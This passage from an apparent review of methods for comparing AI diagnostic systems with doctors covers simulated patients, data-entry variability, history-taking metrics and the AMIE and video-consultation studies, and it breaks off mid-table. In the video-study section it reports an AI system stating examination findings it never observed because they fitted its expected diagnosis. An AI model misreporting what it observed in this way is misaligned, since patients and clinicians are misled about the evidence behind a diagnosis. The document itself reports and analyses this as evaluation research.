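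Most of the models gave content broadly similar to that of the human patients, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest. The style was less similar. The human patients averaged 12.9 words per turn, compared with 13.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89.7 for Mixtral-8x7B. All ten models kept closer to the question than the humans did and used fewer fillers and hesitations.

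Length matters because a patient who answers a simple question in 36 words may reveal facts that the interviewer should have had to ask for. The study can't show whether this would change a diagnosis, since the questions came from old transcripts rather than from someone interviewing the models.

How much a simulated patient reveals also depends on the model's instructions. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), psychology experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients based on 30 cases. Each case had two versions, one with a structured profile and one with only the raw case and an instruction to play the role. The experts flagged at least one error in 4 of the 30 interviews with structured profiles, compared with 16 of the 30 without them. They also flagged excessive disclosure less often with the profiles. Their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 interviews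 with the profiles and 24 without.

*A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 interviews in which experienced clinicians tended to rate the virtual patient's symptoms as more severe than the script specified. A patient who sounds sicker than intended would lead both doctors and software to give advice that counts as over-triage. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) also lists inconsistent personas and invented clinical details among the known problems.

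Language models can vary the patient in ways that would otherwise require many actors. Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on simulated patients with different personalities. It handled many of them well but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy. However, AMIE also played the patients in its own training conversations. If a study lets a model interview a copy of itself, the patient may describe symptoms in the way the interviewer handles best, much as Babylon's employees might have done.

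On this evidence, language-model patients are useful for trial runs and for extra tests like the one on literacy. They shouldn't replace people in the main comparison until someone shows that doctors and software each reach the same diagnoses with them as they do with people.

### When a clinician does the typing

In a role-play study, the doctor interprets the patient's own words, but a symptom checker with menus relies on the person entering the data to interpret them first. Suppose a patient says, "My chest goes tight on the stairs, but it wears off when I stop," and the menu offers chest pain, shortness of breath and heartburn. A GP would recognise a typical description of angina, a sign of heart disease, and select chest pain. A layperson might well select shortness of breath. When a GP enters the data, the checker's score therefore partly reflects the GP's diagnostic skill.

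In his review of the 2018 study, Coiera wrote that a human had to translate the vignette into terms that Babylon's software recognised, and may sometimes have made clinical inferences to get a match. The knowledge behind those inferences, he wrote, would be "external to Babylon and yet contribute to its performance". The study did not measure the effect. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* also relied on physicians to enter symptoms, and acknowledges that they are more likely than patients to fill gaps in a vignette correctly and may understand the terms better.

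In Babylon's 2016 study, the app's accuracy was 88.2% when actors entered the cases and 90.2% when a medical expert did, a difference of two cases out of 102.

Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, found a much larger effect among people without medical training. Groups of three testers entered the same 114 vignettes into the Healthily checker under increasingly strict instructions. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

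| Instructions to the testers | Agreement on the top diagnosis (kappa) | Cases where all three got the same top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the main complaint yourself | 0.49 | 36 of 114 |
| Use the main complaint provided | 0.66 | 62 of 114 |
| Also decline any symptom that the vignette doesn't mention | 0.72 | 73 of 114 |

Even under the strictest instructions, the checker's accuracy was 43.9% with one tester, 50.9% with another and 57.0% with the third. The software, the cases and the answer key were the same, so the 13-point spread came from the testers. All three entered the case exactly as written in only 35 of the 114 cases. When Meczner and colleagues counted only faithful entries, and repeated the cases that nobody had entered correctly, accuracy was 56.1%, compared with the three testers' average of 50.6%. The researchers worked for Healthily, which has an interest in blaming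 low scores on data entry, but it's hard to see what else could explain the spread.

Free-text chat removes part of the problem because there is no menu. Tu and colleagues' actors typed their answers to AMIE and to the doctors through the same kind of chat window, and AMIE had to interpret the words itself, so any misunderstanding rightly counted against it. But the actor still chooses the words, and a resident who types "the pain radiates to my jaw" has already turned a patient's experience into a textbook symptom, which helps whoever is reading.

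A symptom checker with a text box can still misinterpret what a patient types. In March 2023, Meczner and colleagues entered 51 complaints in several wordings into three checkers, one with free text and two with menus or search boxes. The checkers earned between 52.9% and 68.0% of the available points for recognising what the tester meant. Today's language models should do better with everyday wording, but a study can test this only if its patients use such wording.

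### Keeping the two interviews alike

Because performers differ so much, the same person should play a given patient for both the doctor and the software. Babylon's 2016 study never let an actor play the same vignette twice. This kept actors from getting used to a case, but it meant that a doctor and a nurse given the same case saw different performers. In the 2018 study, one GP played each vignette for all the doctors and the chatbot.

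A performer who plays the same patient twice has rehearsed the case by the second consultation and may have noticed which facts interested the first interviewer. If the software always came last, it would get the better-prepared patient. Tu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the consultations, which spreads the effect of rehearsal evenly but doesn't remove it. Baker and colleagues don't report doing this.

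Having a second person play some of the cases also helps show whether the result depends on the performer. Tu and colleagues had actors in both Canada and India play 40 of their 159 cases, and neither AMIE's performance nor the doctors' differed between the two countries.

Someone then needs to check that the performers kept to the script. Shah and colleagues did this by reviewing their video recordings. With text chat, the transcript already contains everything the patient said. For data entry, Meczner and colleagues recommend comparing the entries with the vignette whenever testers get different results, and repeating or excluding faulty entries. The reviewer shouldn't know the right diagnosis, or they might look harder for faults in the runs that got it wrong.

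No script covers every question a symptom checker might ask. One of Meczner and colleagues' vignettes mentioned multiple sexual partners but not whether the patient used protection, and all three testers guessed that the patient did not. In other cases, the checker required testers to specify whether a cough was dry or produced phlegm, but the vignette listed only "cough".

Researchers have handled questions the script doesn't answer in different ways. Middleton and colleagues' actors asked a supervising clinician. Meczner and colleagues' strictest rule was to deny anything the vignette didn't mention, which keeps testers consistent but makes the patient deny symptoms a real one might have. Kopka and Feufel recommend answering "not sure" where possible, having at least two people enter every case, and using the advice that most of them receive. Answering "not sure" avoids inventing facts,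 but a real patient would know some of the answers, such as whether they had used protection. These rules also affect checkers more than doctors, because a checker that asks 40 questions will go beyond the script more often than a doctor who asks 15.

Pilot consultations before the study can reveal many of the questions the script doesn't answer. When a new question comes up during the study, the fairest solution is for a clinician with no stake in the result to decide the answer and add it to the script, so that the patient gives the same answer if asked again.

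## Measuring history-taking separately from diagnosis

A role-played consultation can end in the wrong diagnosis because the interviewer never asked the question that mattered, or because they asked it and misread the answer. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first fault with a patient who has had a headache for about three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to permanent blindness. One interviewer asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and changes in vision. The patient confirms all three, and the interviewer diagnoses the condition correctly. Another asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache.

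A third interviewer might ask about the jaw and the eyes, hear the same answers as the first, and still diagnose a tension headache. The second and third interviewers both score zero for accuracy, though the second needs better questions and the third needs better medical judgement. The distinction also matters when software beats doctors. If the software did better because it asked more questions, doctors might catch up with a checklist or a longer appointment. If it was better at interpreting the answers, a doctor could do the interview and give the software the transcript.

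### How much an interview brings out

The most direct measure is the share of the scripted facts that the interviewer elicits. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, call it the information coverage rate:

coverage = relevant facts elicited ÷ relevant facts in the case

An interviewer who brings out 8 of 20 relevant facts scores 40% for coverage. A model with higher coverage can still be much less accurate at diagnosis. On 200 skin cases, GPT-5 elicited 54.9% of the facts and diagnosed 75.0% of cases correctly, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B elicited 71.9% of the facts but diagnosed only 20.0% correctly.

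Coverage counts every fact equally, so a doctor who asks only about three decisive facts scores lower than a program that works through a long checklist. The measure is therefore likely to favour the software over doctors. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis and that experts may disagree about which are necessary.

Counting turns or words shows what the interview cost the patient, and dividing the relevant facts by the number of turns gives a rough measure of efficiency. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, tested language models on 500 simulated patients with ten conditions, including pneumonia and heart failure. OpenAI's o4-mini took 27.0 turns on average and elicited only 28.7% of the findings in the patients' notes. The researchers also trained two versions of a small model to take histories. One elicited 55.4% of the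 findings in 27.5 turns and put the right diagnosis first in 62.0% of cases. The other elicited fewer findings, 46.2%, but needed only 17.3 turns and was right in 70.0%. (Both had trained on patients with the same ten conditions, so their lead over general-purpose models partly reflects familiarity.)

A comparison with a practising clinician found similar performance, but it involved only 20 cases.

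Turn counts can mislead because one message may contain several questions. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* that their simulated patient's incomplete answers usually followed such messages. Long interviews also aren't always good. In Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues' *Hx2Dx* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of the 50 turns allowed, but GPT-6 Luna was right in 47.4% of cases and Gemma in 25.7%.

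Another approach is to cut the conversation off early and see how good a diagnosis it supports. Tu and colleagues did this with the text consultations from their comparison of doctors and AMIE. They had AMIE list diagnoses from the first part of each conversation, cut off at several lengths. The lists were about equally accurate whether AMIE or a doctor had asked the questions, and the first ten turns were usually enough for an accurate list.

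Cutting off a finished conversation measures how early the interviewer collects the useful facts, while a limit announced in advance also tests how well the interviewer plans. A doctor who expects 20 minutes may begin with open questions and leave the decisive one until later, but would probably ask it sooner if allowed only five questions. When Long and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns for one model, its accuracy rose steeply over the first few turns and then levelled off. Its coverage levelled off slightly later, so the last facts it collected did little to improve its diagnoses.

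Extra questions can make a model's diagnoses worse. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, tested models on simulated patients with up to four conditions at once. They made GPT-5.6 continue for up to 20 questions, past the point where it would have stopped, and recorded its working diagnoses after each one. For patients with four conditions, it had found an average of 1.9 of them by the end, and the extra questions had mostly added wrong diagnoses.

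### What a single question is worth

Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, averaged over the possible answers. Unlike coverage and turn counts, it distinguishes a question that separates two diseases from one that barely helps.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ P(*d*) log₂ P(*d*)

where the sum runs over the candidate diseases *d*. Two equally likely diseases give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. For a yes-or-no question, *MedKGI* (2025), which describes a system that chooses its questions this way, defines the gain as

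expected gain = H(now) − [ P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no) ]

Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely. Ninety per cent of patients with A would answer yes to one question, compared with 10% of those with B. For another question, the figures are 60% and 40%.

| | 90/10 question | 60/40 question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
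| Probability of A after a yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of A after a no | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty left after either answer | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

The 90/10 question provides about 18 times as much information as the 60/40 question, but a coverage score would count each answer as one fact.

Kesmen and colleagues used information gain to compare GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always chose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. A separate statistical model scored the questions from both. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree and got less information from each. It still missed diagnoses when the researchers gave it the tree's evidence or the patient's full record, so it also had trouble interpreting the answers. A simple classifier given the same full record identified exactly the right pair of conditions in most of the two-condition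 cases.

A question that reduces uncertainty doesn't always lead towards the right diagnosis. In an example from *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), a patient with a cough has viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. Asking about pain cuts the uncertainty score from 0.718 to 0.624 but puts a different respiratory infection at the top of the list of diagnoses. Asking about sweating raises the score to 0.723 but puts viral pharyngitis first. Similarly, *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) points out that choosing medical tests by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, can favour a test that preserves a confident but wrong belief over one that would challenge it.

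The most informative next question isn't always the best start to a series of questions, either. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) compared the one-step rule of always asking that question with a system in which a language model chose each question using the conversation and the current disease probabilities. The one-step rule did worse in six of eight comparisons and tied in one.

The calculation needs the probability of each answer for each disease. Some synthetic cases include these probabilities, but for most OSCE scripts someone would have to estimate them, and the estimates could change how the interviewers rank.

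### Marks for danger signs

Information gain also doesn't account for how much harm a missed disease would do. Suppose an interviewer thinks a patient's headache has a 99% chance of being a tension headache and a 1% chance of being giant cell arteritis. The uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so even a question that settled the diagnosis couldn't gain more than that. Such a question could save the patient's sight, but by this measure it is worth less than a sixth of the 90/10 question above.

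Studies need to mark questions about danger signs separately from the diagnosis. Before the consultations begin, clinicians can list the questions that a safe interviewer must ask for each complaint. The interviewer should get the mark for asking, whatever the patient answers, because it is also useful to learn that, for example, a patient's vision is normal. In the AMIE study, the specialists who rated the consultations had notes on the important points a thorough history would cover.

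To discourage lucky guesses, Chouayfati and colleagues propose crediting a correct diagnosis only if the interviewer has gathered enough evidence to support it. Their measure weights symptoms by how common they are in the disease, from 1.0 for symptoms that are always present to 0.1 for very rare ones. However, a common symptom can be a poor guide to the diagnosis. For example, headache is common in giant cell arteritis but is also present by definition in a tension headache. A separate scale would record harms, such as the delay to urgent treatment when giant cell arteritis is missed. The researchers have released their cases and measures but leave testing models to future work.

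### Exchanging transcripts

All these measures describe the interview. To find out how much the interview contributed to the diagnosis, researchers can have the AI diagnose from the doctor's transcript and the doctor from the AI's. The table shows invented results for the four possible combinations of interviewer and diagnostician.

| | Doctors diagnose | Software diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors interview** | 60% | 70% |
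| **Software interviews** | 62% | 72% |

An ordinary comparison gives only the doctors' 60% and the software's 72%, where each does both the interview and the diagnosis. In this example, the software scores 70% when it diagnoses from the doctors' interviews, and the doctors score 62% when they diagnose from the software's interviews. Using the software to diagnose adds ten points whoever did the interview, while using it to interview adds only two, so its lead comes mainly from diagnosis. If the 70% and 62% were swapped, the ordinary comparison would look the same, but the lead would come mainly from interviewing.

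Real results may not separate history-taking from diagnosis so clearly. Doctors might score only 50% from the software's interviews, perhaps because the software never asked the follow-up questions they rely on. The value of an interview would then depend on whether a doctor or the software was using it to make the diagnosis.

Ideally, a reader other than the interviewer would diagnose from each transcript, because the interviewer could follow up on doubtful answers and a later reader cannot. Researchers should also remove any remarks about what the interviewer suspects, so that the reader isn't given the interviewer's opinion along with the facts.

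Tu and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of who took the history and who made the diagnosis. AMIE listed possible diagnoses from its own 159 consultations and from the doctors' consultations with the same simulated patients, and a language model scored the lists. AMIE was about equally accurate with both sets of consultations, and both times its lists were significantly more accurate than the doctors' own. The researchers concluded that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it.

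That is a reasonable reading, but the result shows only that the two sets of interviews were about equally useful to AMIE. Doctors might have found AMIE's interviews more or less useful than their own, and the study didn't test this by having them diagnose from AMIE's interviews. In the SymptomAI study, clinicians who read an AI's interviews diagnosed less accurately than the AI, which fits the idea that AI has an advantage in interpretation. But that study used a different system and different patients, so its result can't substitute for the missing test.

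The finding of no significant difference also doesn't rule out a modest one. If AMIE diagnosed correctly from one transcript but not the other in a fifth of the 159 cases, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way.

AMIE's lead over the doctors was significant at every list length when specialists judged the lists, but when the language model judged them, its lead on the reference diagnosis was significant only if at least the first four conditions counted. The exchange used the model's scores, so the lead it was meant to explain was itself uncertain near the top of the list. AMIE also listed ten conditions, while the doctors listed 5.36 on average, so some of its apparent advantage in interpretation further down the list may come only from listing more conditions.

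Long and colleagues give a complete table of success rates for two language models, averaged over five sets of cases. In their interview method, one model asks the questions and another reviews the evidence.

| | Qwen2.5-7B diagnoses | GPT-5-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B interviews** | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini interviews** | 27.1% | 51.5% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which model made the diagnosis. GPT-5-mini even diagnosed more accurately from the smaller model's interviews than from its own. The test didn't fully separate history-taking from diagnosis, because the diagnosing model also told the interviewer what information was still missing. Some of GPT-5-mini's advantage in the right-hand column may come from steering the questions.

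### Reading a case and interviewing for it

Another way to measure how much accuracy a model loses by interviewing is to give it the whole case, then make it gather the same facts by asking questions. Johri and colleagues did this with 2,000 written cases and language models that are now several generations old. Choosing from four possible answers, GPT-4 was right 82.0% of the time when it read the case and 62.7% when it had to question a simulated patient. Without answer options, it was right 48.6% of the time when it read the case and 26.4% when it had to ask questions. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop on neurosurgery exam questions.

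Missing information explains only part of GPT-4's loss of accuracy. Dermatologists judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of a sample of conversations about skin diseases. When a program rewrote its conversations as single paragraphs, with no new facts, accuracy on the multiple-choice version rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. That recovered about a fifth of the loss, which suggests GPT-4 had some trouble combining facts scattered through a conversation. Without answer options, however, the rewriting made no significant difference.

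Newer models show the same gap. Long and colleagues tested ten, including GPT-5, and report that success fell by "approximately 20%" on average when the models had to question the patient. The drop is in percentage points, from 52.8% to 33.0%, so the models lost more than a third of their successes. GPT-5 fell from 81.0% to 56.8%. The test's rules explain part of the drop. The average rare-disease case contained about 35 facts, including examination and test results, but the simulated patient revealed at most two facts per answer and the interview ended after 16 turns.

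Ravenda and colleagues built a larger test from 1,000 real cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model began with a one-sentence referral and could question a simulated patient or request examinations and tests. Every model did much worse this way than when it read the full case. The researchers then took the interviews by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate interviewer, removed its final diagnoses, and had all the models diagnose from those interviews. The table counts partly correct diagnoses as successes.

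| | Full case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Llama and Ministral were roughly twice as accurate when given transcripts of GLM's interviews, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is gathering evidence. This is persuasive for the weaker models, but the transcripts included GLM's written descriptions of scans and other images, so those models received some of GLM's interpretation along with the facts.

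The case is less clear for the strongest models. GPT-6 Luna lost 36.5 points when it had to interview, and GLM's transcripts restored only 8.9 of them. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the rest to evidence that GLM never collected, but some of it may come from the difficulty of reading a long conversation, as with GPT-4. Having the full case is also an unfair advantage, because it includes every test the hospital's doctors ordered. A biopsy result may all but reveal the diagnosis, and the choice of tests hints at what those doctors suspected. Some of the gap therefore reflects the benefit of the doctors' work rather than the questioning of the patient.

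### Why AMIE's result looks different

Ravenda and colleagues found that models were limited mainly by how they gathered evidence, while Tu and colleagues found that AMIE gathered it about as well as doctors did. These findings can both be true because the benchmarks compare a model's interview with a complete case file, whereas the AMIE study compares it with a doctor's interview. If AMIE and the doctors both missed a third of the important facts, AMIE would match the doctors at gathering evidence but still be much less accurate than it would be with the full case. The benchmark studies don't show how much accuracy doctors would lose if they had to interview the patient instead of reading the full case, and the loss could be large.

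Exchanging transcripts also shows only the differences between the particular participants. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B differed much more in diagnosis than in interviewing, so changing the diagnostician mattered most. GLM interviewed far better than Llama, so changing the interviewer made a big difference for that pair. AMIE's result similarly applies only to AMIE and the 20 doctors it was compared with, who were working in an unfamiliar text chat.

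Training could explain some of the difference. Google trained AMIE on thousands of simulated consultations and had it list the missing information before each reply, while most of the benchmark models were general-purpose systems. In Zhou and colleagues' study, training raised the share of findings that the base model elicited from 15.7% to 46.2% or 55.4%, depending on the method.

The patients and cases differed too. AMIE's patients were actors, who sometimes volunteer facts that a strict program would withhold. AMIE could usually produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses from the first ten turns of a conversation, whether AMIE or a doctor had conducted it. If the important facts came out that easily, a good interviewer had little chance to do better than a mediocre one. The journal cases were often rare or atypical, and diagnosing many of them depended on ordering the right test.

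A fairly cheap extension of the AMIE study could test these explanations. Doctors who hadn't taken part could diagnose from AMIE's interviews, the original doctors' interviews and the full scripts, with different doctors reading each version of a case. AMIE could do the same. The diagnoses from interviews would complete the two-by-two table, and comparing them with the diagnoses from scripts would show how much accuracy each side loses when it has to gather the information by interview.

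## Fair conditions for the doctors: text chat, video and time

In the AMIE study, the doctors and AMIE used the same live chat window, but only AMIE normally works that way. Researchers can give both sides identical conditions or let each work in its usual way, and this choice can determine which side does better.

A 20-minute limit on consultations is much tighter for a doctor who types than for one who speaks, and it hardly restricts a language model at all. A doctor who types 40 words a minute would need three minutes to explain a diagnosis in 120 words. The doctor could say the same thing on the phone in less than a minute, and a language model can write it in seconds.

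Conditions can also be unequal if the software has reference works built in and the doctors have none. In ordinary practice, a doctor can look up a drug dose, open the patient's records or ask a colleague. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares a version of AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 cases that each spanned several visits. This version drew on clinical guidelines and official drug lists to plan treatment. In a test like that, the doctors need access to the same references, or the result partly measures their memory.

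Pay and motivation could help or harm the doctors' results. A doctor who earns a fixed fee per simulated case has a reason to finish quickly, and no real patient will suffer if the diagnosis is wrong. But a doctor who knows that researchers are watching may try harder than usual. Shah and colleagues say this might have happened in their study, because their doctors knew they were being compared with AI. They cite research in which simulated patients visited doctors unannounced and found gaps in care that don't appear when doctors know about the test.

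The choice of doctors matters too. Someone deciding between an app and an appointment wants to know how the app compares with the doctor they would see, but the doctors in a study may be younger, more academic or more used to working on video.

### AMIE by text

Tu and colleagues recruited 20 primary care doctors, ten in Canada and ten in India, who had finished specialist training 3 to 25 years earlier (median 7). Each of the 159 simulated patients had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The actors had instructions to end each conversation within 20 minutes. AMIE or the doctor then filled in a form with three to ten possible diagnoses and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.

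Three specialists from a pool of 33 rated each case. They scored AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the patient actors did so on 25 of 26. The three measures without a significant difference were whether the advice about seeing someone in person or by video was appropriate, whether the answers were free of invented information, and how well the interviewer acknowledged mistakes. AMIE was also more accurate at diagnosis overall. Within specialties, its lead was significant for every length of diagnosis list only in respiratory and internal medicine, though no specialty had more than 33 cases.

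Most of the measures concerned communication and empathy, which are hard for a doctor to show in a text chat. AMIE and the doctors took a similar number of turns, and patients wrote about as much to each, but AMIE wrote considerably more than the doctors. Tu and colleagues suggest that its long, well-organised replies may have given the impression that more time had gone into them. They also concede that the lack of voice and body language may have put the doctors at an unfair disadvantage. Doctors usually message patients about things like repeat prescriptions and test results, and rarely hold live conversations in writing.

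The doctors had two practice sessions, while AMIE had been through several rounds of training, each with 11,686 new simulated dialogues designed to resemble an online chat. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors might have performed differently with a training programme of their own, and write that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice in (tele)medicine". The study is good evidence that AMIE was better than these doctors at diagnosing by live chat, which matters to a patient whose alternative is a doctor on a chat service. It is weaker evidence about how AMIE compares with a doctor on the phone or in a surgery.

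### AI co-clinician by video

Shah and colleagues moved the comparison to live video. They tested AI co-clinician, two other AI systems and a group of three doctors on 20 cases, with medical residents playing the patients. Ten of the cases were run twice, with a different resident each time, so each AI system and the doctors as a group completed 30 consultations, for a total of 120. The residents also scored the consultations, using a checklist written for each case.

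| Share of checklist points | Doctors | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% |
| Danger signs | 87% | 67% |
| Treatment | 88% | 69% |
| Communication and counselling | 92% | 75% |
| Triage | 92% | 92% |

The doctors also scored higher for their lists of possible diagnoses (84% against 73%) and their management plans (90% against 82%), though Shah and colleagues describe AI co-clinician as approaching the doctors on both. Across 140 comparisons, one for each pairing of case and checklist category, the doctors were ahead in 72, AI co-clinician in 19, and 49 were ties.

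Some of the software's errors arose because the consultations took place by video. In one case it tried to test a patient's eye movements by saying "follow my finger", although it had no finger for the patient to follow. In others it reported examination findings that it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the diagnosis it expected. Such errors are less likely in a text chat, because the patient or the case writer has already put the physical signs into words. The choice of cases also made the test harder for the software. Shah and colleagues deliberately chose illnesses in which sights and sounds are critical to the diagnosis, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured the doctors over a text-only system. AI co-clinician could see and hear the patients, but it was weakest at the examinations these cases required.

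The three doctors weren't typical either, since all were senior physicians at two American teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford. Colleagues at the same two hospitals wrote the cases, and the residents who scored the consultations worked there too. The doctors didn't know the diagnoses in advance, but they probably shared the case writers' ideas about what a good consultation includes. A family doctor with different training might have asked different questions and scored lower.

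The software also had practical handicaps. It couldn't search the web or use other clinical tools, and it was probably slow. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) later ran the same architecture in simulated conversations and found that it took 21.4 seconds on average to reply, compared with 2.6 seconds for their own system. During a long silence in a video call, patients may repeat themselves or assume that the connection has failed. In the earlier study, however, the researchers repeated a few of the AI consultations after timeouts and crashes, which real patients might not have been willing to do.

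### AMIE by video

Nagda and colleagues enabled AMIE to speak to patients and see them, and tested it on 100 new cases. Fifteen professional actors played the patients. Each patient consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat and one of ten American primary care doctors by video.

These doctors had much better conditions than those in the first AMIE study. The researchers chose them partly for their experience of urgent care or telemedicine, and had them practise on 20 other cases in a pilot. The software looked like an ordinary video-call program. Another 20 primary care doctors judged the results, using general ratings and a 20-point checklist for each case.

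| | AMIE by video | AMIE by text | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference diagnosis listed first | 91% | 90% | 77% |
| Reference diagnosis in top three | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Checklist: overall | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Checklist: history-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Checklist: observation and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Checklist: clinical reasoning | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Checklist: treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
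| Checklist: communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |

AMIE's video consultations scored significantly higher than the doctors' in every row of the table except the top-three diagnoses. AMIE's consultations averaged 8.9 minutes and the doctors' averaged 9.3, so longer consultations don't explain AMIE's higher scores.

The largest gap was in observation and examination. The published example case shows what earned these points. A 38-year-old woman has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week and has been taking ibuprofen almost daily for knee pain. Four of the 20 points are for seeing where she indicates the pain is, assessing her visible discomfort, checking for signs such as fatigue or pallor, and noting that she isn't in severe distress. A doctor might notice all this at a glance, but a judge can give credit only for what the doctor says aloud or writes down afterwards.

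If we assume that every case divided its points as this one does, we get the overall scores in the table. On that assumption, observation and examination made up a fifth of the points but more than a third of AMIE's lead. Without them, AMIE would still have had a clear but smaller lead, scoring about 85% to the doctors' 73.5%.

These examinations also may not have helped much with diagnosis. AMIE by text couldn't see the patients and earned only 41% of the examination points, yet it named the right condition first about as often as AMIE by video. Nagda and colleagues report that the doctors often relied on questions instead of guiding patients through movements, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. They say further work is needed to establish whether such remote examinations are worth the patient's time and effort. Until then, a low examination score means that the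 doctors left out something on the checklist, but it doesn't establish that their patients were worse off.

The ten doctors had between one and nine years' experience after specialist training, averaging 4.5. The judges averaged about 15 years. None of the ten had the decades of practice that patients' doctors often have. More experienced doctors wouldn't necessarily have scored higher, though, since seniority made little difference in the 2016 comparison with symptom checkers.

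### Cameras off and extra drafts

In the third study, the researchers asked the doctors to keep their cameras off, because AMIE had no face to show and they didn't want appearance to influence the ratings. The doctors could see the patient, but the patient could see neither the doctor nor AMIE.

The patient actors still rated the doctors somewhat higher for building rapport and partnership, though the differences weren't significant. The doctors might have had a clear lead on these measures if faces had been visible. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that the rule made the doctors' side of the comparison less realistic.

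Hiding the doctor could also make an examination harder. On an ordinary video call, a doctor can raise both arms and say "do this", but with the camera off, the doctor has to describe the movement. AMIE had to describe movements too, but Google had made guided examinations a major focus of its development. It's unclear how much hiding the doctors mattered. Patients couldn't see the doctors in Shah and colleagues' study either, and those doctors earned 73% of the examination points, but on different cases with a different checklist.

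The extra computation is more directly relevant to diagnosis. After each call, AMIE and the doctors filled in a long form asking for up to ten diagnoses, the signs they had noticed, tests, treatments, the likely course of the illness and the reasoning behind the plan. AMIE had to answer within seconds during the call, but it had more time for the form, so it wrote several drafts and combined them into one answer. The judges used these forms, along with the recordings and transcripts. The 91% is therefore the accuracy of the combined answers, and it doesn't show how often AMIE would have been right with a single attempt.

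Whether it is unfair to let AMIE combine drafts depends on what the study is meant to test. A patient who wants the best available answer is no worse off if the software spends another minute on drafts. But if the aim is to test whether AMIE reasons better than a doctor from the same conversation with similar effort, the doctors should also be allowed to revise their answers or discuss them with a colleague. Scoring AMIE's first draft as well as the combined answer would show how much the extra drafting added.

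The drafts can't account for all of AMIE's lead, because AMIE also scored higher than the doctors for history-taking (86% to 78%), which happens during the call. Its lead was larger, at 14 points, in clinical reasoning, where extra drafts could have helped.

### How much the medium matters

AMIE led by video as well in the third study, which rules out the simple explanation of the first two results, that text chat favoured the AI and video restored the doctors' natural advantage. But the three results can't be used to measure the effect of the medium, because almost everything else changed between the studies too.

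| | AMIE by text | AI co-clinician by video | AMIE by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying models | PaLM 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro |
| Cases | 159 across six specialties | 20 that depend on sights and sounds | 100 that actors could perform |
| Doctors | 20 in Canada and India | 3 at US teaching hospitals | 10 in the US, early in their careers |
| Patients | Medical students, residents and nurse practitioners | Residents | Professional actors |
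| Judges of medical quality | 33 specialists | The residents who played the patients | 20 primary care doctors |
| Ahead overall | AMIE | Doctors | AMIE |

Better software probably explains part of the change between the two video studies. Nagda and colleagues ran their system and the older architecture on Shah and colleagues' 20 cases, with one language model playing the patient and another scoring the conversation. The new system did substantially better, even though the researchers had given the old one a newer model. No doctors took part in that test, so it can't show whether the new system would have outperformed the three academic physicians. The ten doctors in the later study may also have been easier to outperform.

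The best evidence on the effect of the medium comes from the pilot that the ten doctors used for practice. Nagda and colleagues had AMIE and the doctors each handle the same 20 cases by text, by voice alone and by video. The same actor played a given patient in all six consultations, and no doctor saw the same case twice. The table shows the average share of checklist points.

| | Text | Voice | Video |
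|---|---|---|---|
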